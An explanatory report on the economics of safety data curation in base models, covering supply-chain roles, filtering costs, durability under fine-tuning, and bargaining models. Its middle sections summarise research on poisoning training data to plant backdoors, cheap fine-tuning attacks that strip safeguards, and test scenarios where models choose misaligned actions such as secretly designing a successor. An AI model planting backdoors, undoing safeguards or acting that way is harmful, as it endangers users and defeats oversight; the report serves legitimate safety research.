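# Who pays for safe training data in base models when fine-tuners get the benefit

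## How safety work is divided between base-model developers and fine-tuners

A base model is a general-purpose AI model that a company trains on a large and varied body of data so that others can adapt it. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a much smaller set of their own examples. A fine-tuner might sell the result as a coding assistant or a tool that writes up medical appointments. Fine-tuners rarely see the base model's training data, but their products can inherit its faults. Data curation, which here means choosing, removing, rewriting or adding training data to improve safety, falls largely to the base-model developer. The developer does this work once and pays for it, but much of the benefit goes to fine-tuners, their customers and the public. This gives some reason to suspect that developers do too little of it. The strength of that reason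 depends first on who can do which part of the work.

### From data supplier to user

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the underlying language model, and the app's maker fine-tunes it on data from two unrelated hospitals. At least four organisations therefore shape what the app writes, not counting the companies that supplied computing power or the original text.

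*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to chart relationships among about 9,700 organisations, from chip makers through data suppliers and annotators to base-model developers, application builders and consumers. In the paper, one organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and the recipient is downstream. These relationships are less tidy than the phrase "supply chain" suggests, because many firms occupy several positions at once. OpenAI, for example, trains models, sells access to them and runs its own chatbot. Faulty data therefore also hurts OpenAI as a seller of finished products, which gives it a reason to clean the data whatever its business customers want.

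Five roles matter for data safety: the data supplier, the base-model developer, the fine-tuner, the deployer and the user. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished system, such as a clinic, and may also be the fine-tuner. Nobody in this chain has all the relevant information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know their models' limits and failure modes but not how others will use them. Fine-tuners are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, though they adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about a fault that someone earlier in the chain has already found.

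Hopkins and colleagues note that nobody can easily tell which of a model's ingredients is responsible for which behaviour, and they compare the ingredients to a blended soup rather than Lego bricks. They add that a downstream firm may be unable to reverse an upstream choice and may have to change supplier to get what it wants.

### Training stages and ways of access

A language model is first pretrained, which means it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training is a shorter, later stage that shapes the model's behaviour, typically with example conversations and then with pairs of better and worse answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the proportions. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each was pretrained on 500 billion tokens, then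 trained on another 50 billion of higher quality in a closing phase called midtraining. The example conversations in post-training contained about 4 billion tokens, under one per cent of the total. A fine-tuner normally starts work after most or all of this training is complete.

One of the two main ways a fine-tuner can get access to a base model is through a paid hosted service. The fine-tuner uploads its examples, and the developer trains and runs the customised model on its own machines. OpenAI is winding down its self-serve version of this service. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company stopped admitting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Their existing models will run until OpenAI retires the base models they are built on.

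The other way is to download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and modify, usually without paying. The developer then has no sale through which to recover the cost of curating its data, and it cannot recall the copies. Most adaptations on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, are built on a few model families. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts Alibaba's Qwen at 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations by February 2026, and Meta's Llama at 11%. These figures count uploaded models regardless of use or value, so they are weak evidence about money, but they show how many models one company's data decisions can affect. On a smaller scale, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 derivatives to one IBM base model.

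Some arrangements fall in between. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to a Moonshot statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), Cursor accessed the model through another company's hosted platform under a commercial partnership. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) describes a service that sells customers access to curated data as well as a model. Customers start from checkpoints, the saved states of a model at earlier points in its training, and blend their own data with data that Amazon has curated.

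### What can be wrong with the data

Data safety covers several hazards that have little in common except the route by which they enter a model.

Illegal images are the clearest case. In 2025 Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of items of suspected child sexual abuse material to the US clearinghouse for such reports. It had found them in data gathered for AI training and removed them before training, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), which republished a Bloomberg investigation. Amazon's scanner compares files with a database of known images, using a deliberately loose threshold that produces many false positives. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic told Bloomberg that they also search their training data. A fine-tuner can scan the images it adds, but not training data it does not hold. Even Amazon, which got the material from external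 sources, said it lacked the details about its origin that investigators would need.

Dangerous technical knowledge needs a different kind of filter because the text is often legal and scientifically respectable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material on dual-use biology, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and a small classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, could then judge the flagged ones. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Only whoever assembles the training data can do this. The deployer still has part of the job, because the filtered models could use dangerous information when a prompt or a search tool supplied it.

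Toxic text and sexual content are more familiar targets for filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) states that most frontier labs do basic filtering for safety, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes typical steps: removing sexual content, sensitive personal data and near-duplicate passages. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and a crude filter discards the whole document. Fine-tuners can also train a model to avoid toxic output, but *Safety Pretraining* (2025) calls the improvement from such later training superficial at best, since determined testers can still elicit it.

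An attacker may also poison training data by planting documents that make a model misbehave when a particular cue appears. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over twenty times more clean text than the smallest. The planted behaviour in those tests was only to produce gibberish. The team found much the same pattern when it poisoned fine-tuning data, so developers and fine-tuners each have their own data to guard. Fine-tuners also cannot count on catching what the developer missed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that planted behaviour could survive later training on clean data without showing up in ordinary capability tests.

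The last hazard is text that teaches a model bad conduct without containing anything illegal or dangerous. Tice and colleagues tested whether stories about AI systems affect the behavior of models trained on them. They gave their models invented situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly designing a successor to serve the model's own goals. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about misbehaving AI, at about 1% of the training text, raised this to 51%, while adding the same amount about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. On a second set of questions, for which the team had written no documents, the documents about misbehaving AI did not raise the rate, but those about well-behaved AI lowered it from 40% to 6%. The evidence that good examples help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that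 bad ones harm.

### Why so much of the work comes early

Access partly explains how safety work is divided. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that data curation requires substantial computing resources, large datasets and access to the training pipeline. A small firm that has downloaded a finished model typically has none of these.

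The other part is how models retain what they have learned. According to the same review, safety fine-tuning tends to put a wrapper over a capability that remains in the model. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning can undo existing safeguards on open-weight models. Removing the capability itself risks removing useful knowledge too. *Pristine Models* (2026) describes this trade-off in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, where more aggressive removal after training did more damage to what the model was supposed to keep. Isolating the restricted concepts during training gave better results than the best-balanced of those removal methods. For text, *DETER* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which human preference signals helped more during pretraining than in later fine-tuning.

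The division of labour is not absolute. *Pristine Models* accepts that later removal will still have a role, because nobody can filter for a hazard that nobody has yet recognised. Work on the base model can also start late, since Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit by adding good examples only in the last tenth of base training. A well-funded fine-tuner could in principle do this itself, starting from a checkpoint saved before that stage, of the kind AWS offers. But its spending would cover only its own model, and every other fine-tuner would have to pay for the same work again.

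### Externalities and an example with ten fine-tuners

Economists call a benefit that goes to people who did not pay for it a positive externality, and those who enjoy it while leaving others to pay are free-riding. The usual result is underinvestment. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares the developer's spending with the level that would maximise the combined profit of the developer and downstream firms, and with the level that would maximise market welfare, which also includes consumers. In the paper's mathematical model, the developer's safety work helps every downstream firm, whereas a firm's own work helps only itself. The developer may spend less than either level because it does not receive the full value of its work.

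*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes repair, which corrects a harm, from prevention, which stops it from occurring. Suppose ten fine-tuners share one base model, and a defect in its training data would cost each of them an expected $8 million. Each fine-tuner can eliminate its own loss by repairing its copy for $6 million, or the developer can prevent the defect for all ten at a total cost of $40 million.

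| What happens | Cost to the developer | Cost to each fine-tuner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0 | 8 | 80 |
| Each fine-tuner repairs its own copy | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| The developer prevents the defect | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Prevention costs the eleven firms the least in total, but the developer spends the entire 40 and saves nothing. It will therefore do nothing unless somebody pays it to prevent the defect or charges it for failing to. Each fine-tuner will then make its own repair, since that costs 6 and the alternative costs 8, and the group will spend 20 more than prevention would have cost.

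In theory, a fee above 4 and below 6 from each fine-tuner would leave all eleven firms better off than ten separate repairs. But no fine-tuner would pay the full 40 alone to save itself 6. Seven of them could cover the cost by paying just under 6 each, but if the developer had no way to withhold the clean model, the other three would get it for nothing, and every fine-tuner would prefer to be one of those three. A developer can refuse customers who don't pay if it offers the model as a hosted service, but not if it has posted the model for anyone to download.

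Tsoy's two measures cover only the market, but harm may also fall on people outside it. Suppose the fine-tuner now bears only 3 of the same loss of 8, and members of the public bear the other 5. The firms would then lose only 30 between them, so they would not spend 40 on prevention even if they were a single company. No fine-tuner would spend 6 on a repair that saves it 3. Society as a whole would still lose 80. A bargain among the firms can correct underinvestment by the industry's own standard and still leave too little spending on preventing harm to the public.

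Whether real markets resemble the table depends on whether the prevention lasts, whether anyone pays for it, and whether buyers can see it. If fine-tuning undid part of it and each firm still had to spend 3 on repairs, the total would be 70, and ten separate repairs would cost less, at 60. If the prevention does last, the developer still has to recover its 40 from the 60 it saves the others, through its price or some other way. A fine-tuner will pay extra only for what it can check. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company chose Kimi K2.5 based on its own tests of coding-related skills and on how well the model performs when running. A fine-tuner with no comparable test for clean training data has little reason to pay even 4 for it.

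## What upstream data curation costs and how much of it survives fine-tuning

In the example with ten fine-tuners, prevention was worth paying for only if its effects lasted. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that whether they last depends on what the developer wants to prevent. Filters that keep a language model from learning specialised facts have held up well under ordinary fine-tuning, while attempts to shape a model's behaviour have had more mixed results. The computing cost of curation is usually small compared with the cost of training, although the best-known percentage understates it.

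### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that lacked knowledge of the biology behind weapons and would still lack it after tampering. They used Llama 3.3 70B, a large open-weight model, to extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the scientific papers that specialists had already identified as relevant. The model then checked the terms a second time, which left a list of 6,178. They flagged as suspicious any document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

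The classifier then had to process only the suspicious documents. It was trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to distinguish dangerous material from ordinary biology and from text on other subjects. The team's strong filter skipped the classifier and used only the keyword list. The weak filter did the same in the main pretraining stage but used the classifier in midtraining, which cut the share of documents removed there from 9.36% to 4.96%.

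The team measured the effect of filtering with a public multiple-choice test on dual-use biology, which uses harmless questions as proxies for dangerous knowledge. Models can often guess the right option from its wording, so the team dropped every question that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strongly filtered model scored 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. On a harder version that scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives, filtering lowered the score from 36% to 24%, no better than chance. The average score on four general tests fell only slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

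The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the specialists' papers. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models that had only post-training safeguards. Most fine-tuners aren't trying to restore dangerous knowledge, so the test with harmless data matters more to them. The same amount of training on Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology. That training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity in response to harmful material.

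Filtering gave no protection when the prompt contained the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered and unfiltered models 1,000 questions, each with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer, and both kinds of model did well. The researchers point out that this could be useful in a hosted service, where the provider could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped against supplied passages, but no defense they tried worked when an attacker combined those passages with fine-tuning.

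Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a fine-tuning attack of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in rented chips. The main obstacle for an attacker is probably finding good training material. O'Brien and colleagues had such material because other researchers had spent more than $200,000 on the test and the datasets behind it. O'Brien's team thinks truly dangerous material may be even harder to assemble.

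Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for models that work with the amino-acid sequences of proteins instead of words. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the largest model clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins and left it about as good on other proteins. But viral sequences are mostly public and free, so the team could fine-tune on what it had removed. Restoring the largest model's performance took at most 20 chip-hours, or $79.

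Recovery took more resources in larger models, so filtering might be a more serious obstacle in much larger ones. Even fine-tuning on permitted proteins partly undid the filter's effect. It closed 63% of the original gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on one set of viral tests and 33% on another, although an unfiltered model given the same extra training still did better. Fine-tuning the language models on Wikipedia articles had no such effect, perhaps because the articles are much less related to dangerous biology than proteins are to one another.

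### What the filtering cost

O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering added 0.83% to the computation needed for training. Training one model took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and the whole two-stage filtering pipeline took about 2.62 × 10²⁰. Less than a third of the pipeline's computation was used to run the classifier over suspicious documents. About half was used to generate extra training examples for the classifier, such as papers rewritten as lectures and exams, so that it would recognise the subject outside scientific journals.

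The same paper gives a second measure in a footnote. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, the Nvidia chips the team also used to train its models, or about 2,880 chip-hours. Training a model took about 15,600 chip-hours, so filtering added 18% by this measure. It equals 14% of the roughly 20,000 chip-hours that Tice and colleagues needed for a similar model, including post-training.

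The measures differ because a reserved chip costs the same whether it is calculating or idle. During training, each chip sustained about 558 trillion operations a second. If the chips did all of the pipeline's arithmetic in those 2,880 hours, they averaged about 25 trillion, less than 5% of the training rate. The paper does not explain the gap, but the likely reasons are that keyword matching runs on ordinary processors and that a small classifier may not keep a large chip busy. A better-organised run could probably recover much of the lost time. Until then, a developer that rents its chips by the hour should use the 18% figure for its budget.

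The arithmetic is the better guide to what happens at larger scale. A classifier performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, and training takes at least six per parameter for each token. If a classifier with *s* parameters reads a fraction *f* of the text for a model with *N* parameters, its share of the training cost is roughly

*f* × 2*s* ÷ 6*N* = *f* × *s* ÷ 3*N*.

More text raises the costs of filtering and training by the same proportion, but a larger model raises only the cost of training. If the model were ten times the size, the same filter's share of the cost would be about a tenth of what it is now.

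Neither measure includes the most expensive items. The table lists those items alongside the two runs, using the chip-hour prices that Tice and colleagues ($1.75) and Maiwald and colleagues ($4) assume.

| Item | Basis | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One filtering run | 2,880 chip-hours | $5,000 to $11,500 |
| One training run | 15,632 chip-hours | $27,000 to $63,000 |
| Expert papers and test questions | Spent by other researchers | More than $200,000 |
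| All the project's pretraining runs | Contract price | $476,000 |

The expert material cost at least 17 times as much to produce as the filtering run, but the team got it free. For a hazard that nobody has yet catalogued, the developer would have to pay for the labels itself, though other developers could then use them too.

The repeat runs cost even more. A developer needs a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one to learn whether a filter worked and what else it damaged. The $476,000 paid for a series of such models. Unlike the filter's share of computation, this expense does not shrink as models grow, because every full-size comparison requires another full training run. A large developer would presumably test its filters on small models and hope that the results carry over to larger ones.

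The cost figures also leave out the discarded text. The keyword list caught about 98% of the relevant documents in the team's tests, but it also caught many irrelevant ones. When the team had Llama judge about 75,000 suspicious web documents, it labelled only about 11% as relevant. If that sample is typical, the strong filter removed some 34 million documents from the pretraining data to get rid of about 4 million relevant ones. The listed terms included "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "bioinformatics". The general tests show little harm from this, but a fine-tuner building a tool for virologists might notice a loss that those tests miss. The fine-tuner would bear that loss, while the public would get most of the benefit of a model that knows less about weapons.

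### Adding good examples, and what it does to ability

Curators can add text as well as remove it. Tice and colleagues added text about well-behaved AI, which cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. They also tried a filter that removed discussion of AI, which discarded 9.3% of the pretraining documents and lowered the rate only to 31%.

Customers would gain little from a safer base model if the developer's own post-training erased the benefit, so the team gave every model the same post-training, including about 150,000 safety examples. Without any added instruction, the model with the added text then chose the misaligned action 13% of the time, against 35% for the model without it. When a standing instruction told both models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% and 34%. Post-training made the model with the added text slightly worse when it had no standing instruction, perhaps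 because the safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous requests and included little about power-seeking or deception.

The method is cheap. Generating a billion tokens of synthetic text cost about $500, so the 5.5 billion used throughout base training would cost about $2,750, or 8% of the $35,000 cost of one complete training run. In a cheaper version, the team trained a finished base model on one billion more tokens, half of them synthetic. This would cost a few hundred dollars for a model of this size. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, nearly as good a result as adding the synthetic text from the start.

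At that price, a developer saves very little on computing by not adding the text. It may have more reason to worry about the model's ability. Across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, the average score fell from 49% to 45% when the team added the text throughout training, and to 47% when it added the text late in training. Some scores fell further, from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on everyday physical reasoning. The late versions did better on those science questions but lost six points on a broad knowledge test. Some of these differences may be chance, because the team could not afford to repeat its training runs, but a company whose customers choose models by test scores would still hesitate to add the text.

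The content of the added text also matters. The documents that worked described situations similar to those in the test, though the benefit carried over to other questions. Fiction with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, produced much weaker results.

*Safety Pretraining* describes a more thorough approach, used to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM. Its developers scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had another model rewrite unsafe ones with explanation and context. For example, a page selling a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened. They turned the worst material into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into short moral lessons. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens, which would cost $50,000 at the price Tice and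 colleagues paid, although the SafeLM team used a small open model that may have been cheaper to run.

The usual measure for such work is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests a model complies with. The SafeLM team's methods reduced this rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. The team reports no loss on standard ability tests, apart from some unnecessary refusals.

Later researchers disagree about that. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, gave SafeLM and an ordinary model of the same design identical post-training. SafeLM averaged 27% across tests of knowledge, common sense and school mathematics, substantially less than the ordinary model. But Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, found that SafeLM scored 52% on six tests of knowledge and common sense, while their own ordinary model scored 48%. SafeLM was worse at following instructions,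 scoring 13% compared with the ordinary model's 27%.

The choice of comparison probably explains much of the disagreement. SafeLM had trained on six times as much text as the ordinary model that Li and colleagues built, which would raise its scores on tests of knowledge. Shang and colleagues also compared two separately trained models, so the gap they found may reflect more than the safety data. SafeLM's poor scores on following instructions are harder to attribute to the comparison, since SafeLM had more training text. Those scores are also a problem for fine-tuners, who mostly want a model that follows instructions.

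### What fine-tuning wears away

Safety that a developer adds only in post-training can fade even when a customer means no harm and trains on harmless data. Shang and colleagues, whose main aim was to copy safety from one model to another, fine-tuned two models on school mathematics problems. The average attack success rate rose by 11.58 points in the ordinary model, whose safety came from post-training alone. SafeLM, the other model, had received the same post-training but largely kept its safety.

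The usual explanation is that post-training leaves the underlying ability in place and may teach a model little more than to start its reply with a refusal. Further training for another purpose can then accidentally overwrite the refusals. If so, a fine-tuner that starts from an ordinary base model has to retest for safety after each round of training, and may have to restore the refusals.

The good behavior that Tice and colleagues trained into their models survived a similar test. They fine-tuned the models on about 1.9 million harmless conversations, mostly multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed close to their post-training levels.

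The benefit did not survive fine-tuning on bad data. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow kind of harmful advice can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All of them became broadly misaligned, including the one with the good examples. After training on the financial advice, that model recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The maker of a health app could therefore lose the benefit of the developer's work by fine-tuning on one careless batch of its own data.

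Li and colleagues attacked SafeLM by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Its attack success rate rose above 75%, similar to that of their ordinary model. The rate was still above 60% with a text-generation procedure that the SafeLM team had designed to steer the model away from harmful output.

Li and colleagues argue that training only on safe text is not enough to make a model safe, because the model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. They demonstrated this in an invented world of drugs and their effects, where saying that a drug causes heart failure is a useful warning, but telling someone which drug would cause heart failure in a victim is harmful. The team removed all the harmful text and kept the warnings. A small model trained on the rest could still reverse the warnings, and it gave the harmful answer 43% of the time after harmless fine-tuning.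 Removing the warnings as well brought that rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

Their alternative is to train the model to check itself. They divided the pretraining text into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labelled each one safe or unsafe. They inserted each label after its passage, so the model learned to label its own text as it wrote and to stop after an unsafe label. In the invented world, this reduced harmful answers after fine-tuning to 2% without reducing accuracy. By the formula above, labelling all the text with a 600-million-parameter classifier adds about 12% to the computation needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only about 0.1% for a model a hundred times larger.

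In tests with real text and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the method worked as long as the developer controlled how the model was fine-tuned and run. The developer mixed about 30 examples from its own post-training data into the customer's fine-tuning data and changed the prompt format so that the model began each answer with a check. The attack success rate was then zero after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful data, compared with 20.75% and 79.5% without those two measures. A developer can take both measures when it fine-tunes and runs the model for the customer, but it can't impose either on someone who has downloaded the weights. Much of this benefit therefore depends on the developer hosting the model, a service it can charge for.

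### When harmful text is useful

Some evidence suggests that removing harmful text can be a mistake. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compares models pretrained with different amounts of toxic text. Without later correction, the models' output became more toxic as the share of toxic text rose, up to 20% of the total. But models trained with 10% toxic text were easier to correct than models trained on clean text. Even a weak adjustment to their internal activity while they were running made them less toxic than the alternatives, with less damage to their general command of language. Prompting them to behave also worked better.

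A plausible reason is that a model has to recognise toxic language before anyone can teach it to avoid it. Tice and colleagues report a result consistent with this. After post-training, a model given extra stories about misbehaving AI throughout training chose the misaligned action 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the model without them. When the team added the same kind of stories only near the end of base training, the harm persisted, with a rate of about 45% after post-training.

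These findings suggest that cleaner data may not benefit every fine-tuner. A fine-tuner that does its own correction may prefer a base model trained on some toxic text, while one that does none is better off with the clean model, as are its users. A developer cannot serve both with one model unless the developer does the correction itself.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering should work against dangerous knowledge but do little against bad conduct, which would reconcile these results with their own. Making a pathogen takes precise facts found in only a small number of documents, while insulting someone or agreeing to a bad request takes no special knowledge and can be learned from almost any part of the training data. They tested the idea on a model that the SafeLM team had trained on filtered text. The model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning attacks than the unfiltered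 version, and more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. The models were small and the hypothesis needs more testing, but it fits most of the evidence so far. The protein models are a partial exception, because the missing knowledge was precise but easy to find and restore.

### Small models and undisclosed filters

All of these experiments used models much smaller than the ones leading companies sell. O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues used 6.9 billion parameters, Li and colleagues used at most 4 billion, and the others used fewer in their pretraining experiments. The biology models were also weak for their size. Even without filtering, the model scored 53% on the full dual-use test, while other open models of roughly similar size scored 61% to 72%. Filtering might work less well on a stronger model that can work out the missing facts from basic biology.

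The little evidence on scale suggests the opposite. Filtering hurt the larger protein models more than the smaller ones, and Maiwald and colleagues cite the same pattern in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. Those results concern what a model knows after training, so they don't show how well a far more capable model would use the same information if a search tool supplied it.

The tests are also proxies. Multiple-choice questions about biology do not measure whether someone could make a weapon with a model's help, and choosing between two described actions is very different from running a company's computer systems for a day. Tice and colleagues' post-training did not include the extensive reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that has become common at leading companies, so we don't know whether the effects of good examples in pretraining would persist through it.

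Developers filter pretraining data but have published few details about it. O'Brien and colleagues found mentions of filtering for harmful content in public 2025 documents from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, including Anthropic's system card (a company's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. None of the documents gave precise details of what the company filtered, what methods it used, how much data it removed or how it judged the result.

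Makers of biological models have been more specific about what they leave out. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, omits a large set of viral proteins. Its developers measured the effect and found that predictions became much worse for viral proteins but little worse elsewhere. Companies that make large language models have such comparisons only if they have paid for repeat training runs. Without these comparisons, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' filters achieve much or whether the companies spend too little on them.

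## How much of the benefit returns to the base-model developer through price

Whether companies spend too little on filtering depends on what the filtering is worth and to whom, which even a full account of their filters would not show. A fine-tuner should be willing to pay more for a base model if it expects fewer accidents or less repair work. If the developer could collect all of that extra value through its fee, it would have a good commercial reason to filter. The theory of how much it can collect is only a few years old, and there is little evidence about what customers actually pay for.

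### Splitting the revenue before the work begins

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, treated the relationship as a game between a generalist, which builds the base model, and a specialist, which adapts it. The two first agree on how to split the revenue from the finished product. The generalist then brings the model to some level of performance, and the specialist improves it further. Each pays for its own work, and revenue depends on the model's final performance.

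When a base-model developer and a fine-tuner share revenue, each has less reason to invest. Suppose each unit of performance earns 1, and each company's cost is the square of the number of units it adds. A single company doing both jobs would add 0.5 units at each stage, because any further improvement would cost more than it earned. If two companies split the revenue evenly, each receives only half of what an extra unit earns, so each stops at 0.25. Total performance is then half as high, and their combined profit is 0.375 instead of 0.5. Changing the split doesn't help here, because giving the developer a larger share leads it to add more and the fine-tuner to add less by the same amount.

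Even a generalist that could dictate the terms would not always take all the revenue. If the specialist can improve the product at half the generalist's cost, the generalist earns most by keeping two thirds of the revenue, because a larger share would discourage too much of the specialist's work.

With many specialists, the generalist collects a share from each, so the same improvement earns it more. Laufer and colleagues call specialists contributors if they improve the model before selling it, free-riders if they sell it unchanged, and abstainers if they don't adopt it. These free-riders still pay the generalist its share, unlike the fine-tuners in the earlier example, who got clean data without paying for it.

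Safety matters in this model only if it raises revenue. Tsoy makes the connection explicit by giving each fine-tuner a cost for accidents.

### Investing first and bargaining later

In Tsoy's model, one developer supplies several competing fine-tuners, and events happen in this order:

1. The developer chooses how much safety data to collect.
2. Each fine-tuner negotiates an access fee with the developer.
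3. Each fine-tuner decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The fine-tuners decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Every company anticipates the later steps. The developer negotiates the fee after it has spent its money, so the fine-tuners no longer need to persuade it to do the work. The fee therefore depends on what the finished model is worth to them, not on what it cost to make. Economists call this disadvantage a hold-up problem, and the generalist in *Fine-Tuning Games* does not face it.

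Each fine-tuner negotiates separately with the developer and takes the other deals as given. The two divide the gain from their deal, which is the extra profit the fine-tuner makes by using the model, after the costs of running it and of any safety data the fine-tuner adds. The developer's bargaining share, φ, is the fraction of that gain it receives. When φ is 0.5, they split the gain equally.

The size of the gain depends partly on accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation. A fine-tuner's cost per unit sold, before the fee, is

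*c* = *a* + *b* ÷ *S*^β,

where ^ marks a power. *S* is the safety level of the product, *a* is the cost that would remain even with perfect safety training, *b* is the accident cost that safety data can reduce, and β sets how quickly more data reduces it. If β is 1, doubling *S* halves the avoidable accident cost.

Both companies' data contribute to the safety level:

*S* = *k* + *n*^ρ.

The fine-tuner's own *k* examples count in full because they match its task. The developer's *n* examples count for less, depending on their transferability ρ, which lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 100 of the developer's examples help every fine-tuner as much as 10 of that fine-tuner's own. An untouched base model starts at *n* = 1 at no cost, so the developer pays λₚ(*n* − 1), where λₚ is its cost per example. A fine-tuner pays λ for each of its own examples.

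Each fine-tuner aims for a target safety level

*T* = (β*bA* ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β)),

where *A* is the profit it loses when its cost per unit rises by one. At this level, another example would cost as much as the accidents it prevented. The fine-tuner supplies whatever the developer has left undone, *T* − *n*^ρ, or nothing if the developer has already reached the target.

As long as the fine-tuners are still adding data, then, more upstream work does not make their products any safer. It saves them money, and the developer takes the fraction φ of that saving from each of its *m* customers. If it charges a subscription, meaning a fixed fee on top of running costs, it stops when its share of the savings no longer covers the next example, at

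*n* = (*m*φρλ ÷ λₚ)^(1 ÷ (1 − ρ)).

Once the developer's work has taken the products past the target, the fine-tuners add nothing, and further upstream work pays only by preventing accidents. The stopping point is then

*n* = (*m*φρβ*bA* ÷ λₚ)^(1 ÷ (1 + ρβ)).

The developer chooses the smaller of the two results, but never less than 1.

### Ten fine-tuners with a target of 6

In one case, ten fine-tuners each have a target of 6 and pay subscription fees. The bargaining share and transferability are both 0.5, and each example costs 1 for the developer and fine-tuners alike. The savings formula gives *n* = (10 × 0.5 × 0.5)² = 6.25, for which the developer pays 5.25. Those examples count for 2.5 towards each fine-tuner's target, so each adds 3.5 of its own. Total spending is 40.25.

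If the eleven companies decided together, they would count the whole saving instead of the developer's half of it. The bargaining share would drop out of the formula, and the developer would collect (10 × 0.5)² = 25 examples. These count for 5, each fine-tuner adds 1, and the total is 34.

| Arrangement | Developer's examples | Examples per fine-tuner | Safety level | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
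| No extra upstream work | 1 | 5 | 6 | 50 |
| Developer decides alone | 6.25 | 3.5 | 6 | 40.25 |
| Joint decision | 25 | 1 | 6 | 34 |

Left to itself, the developer collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the group. The finished products are just as safe, but the group spends 18% more than necessary because ten companies duplicate work that one could have done. Testing only the finished products would not reveal this extra spending.

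The result is sensitive to transferability. At ρ = 0.2, the developer adds no data, but a joint decision would cut total spending by only about 1%. Underinvestment by the developer is expensive when its work is useful to many customers. For data curation, that depends on how much of its effect remains after fine-tuning.

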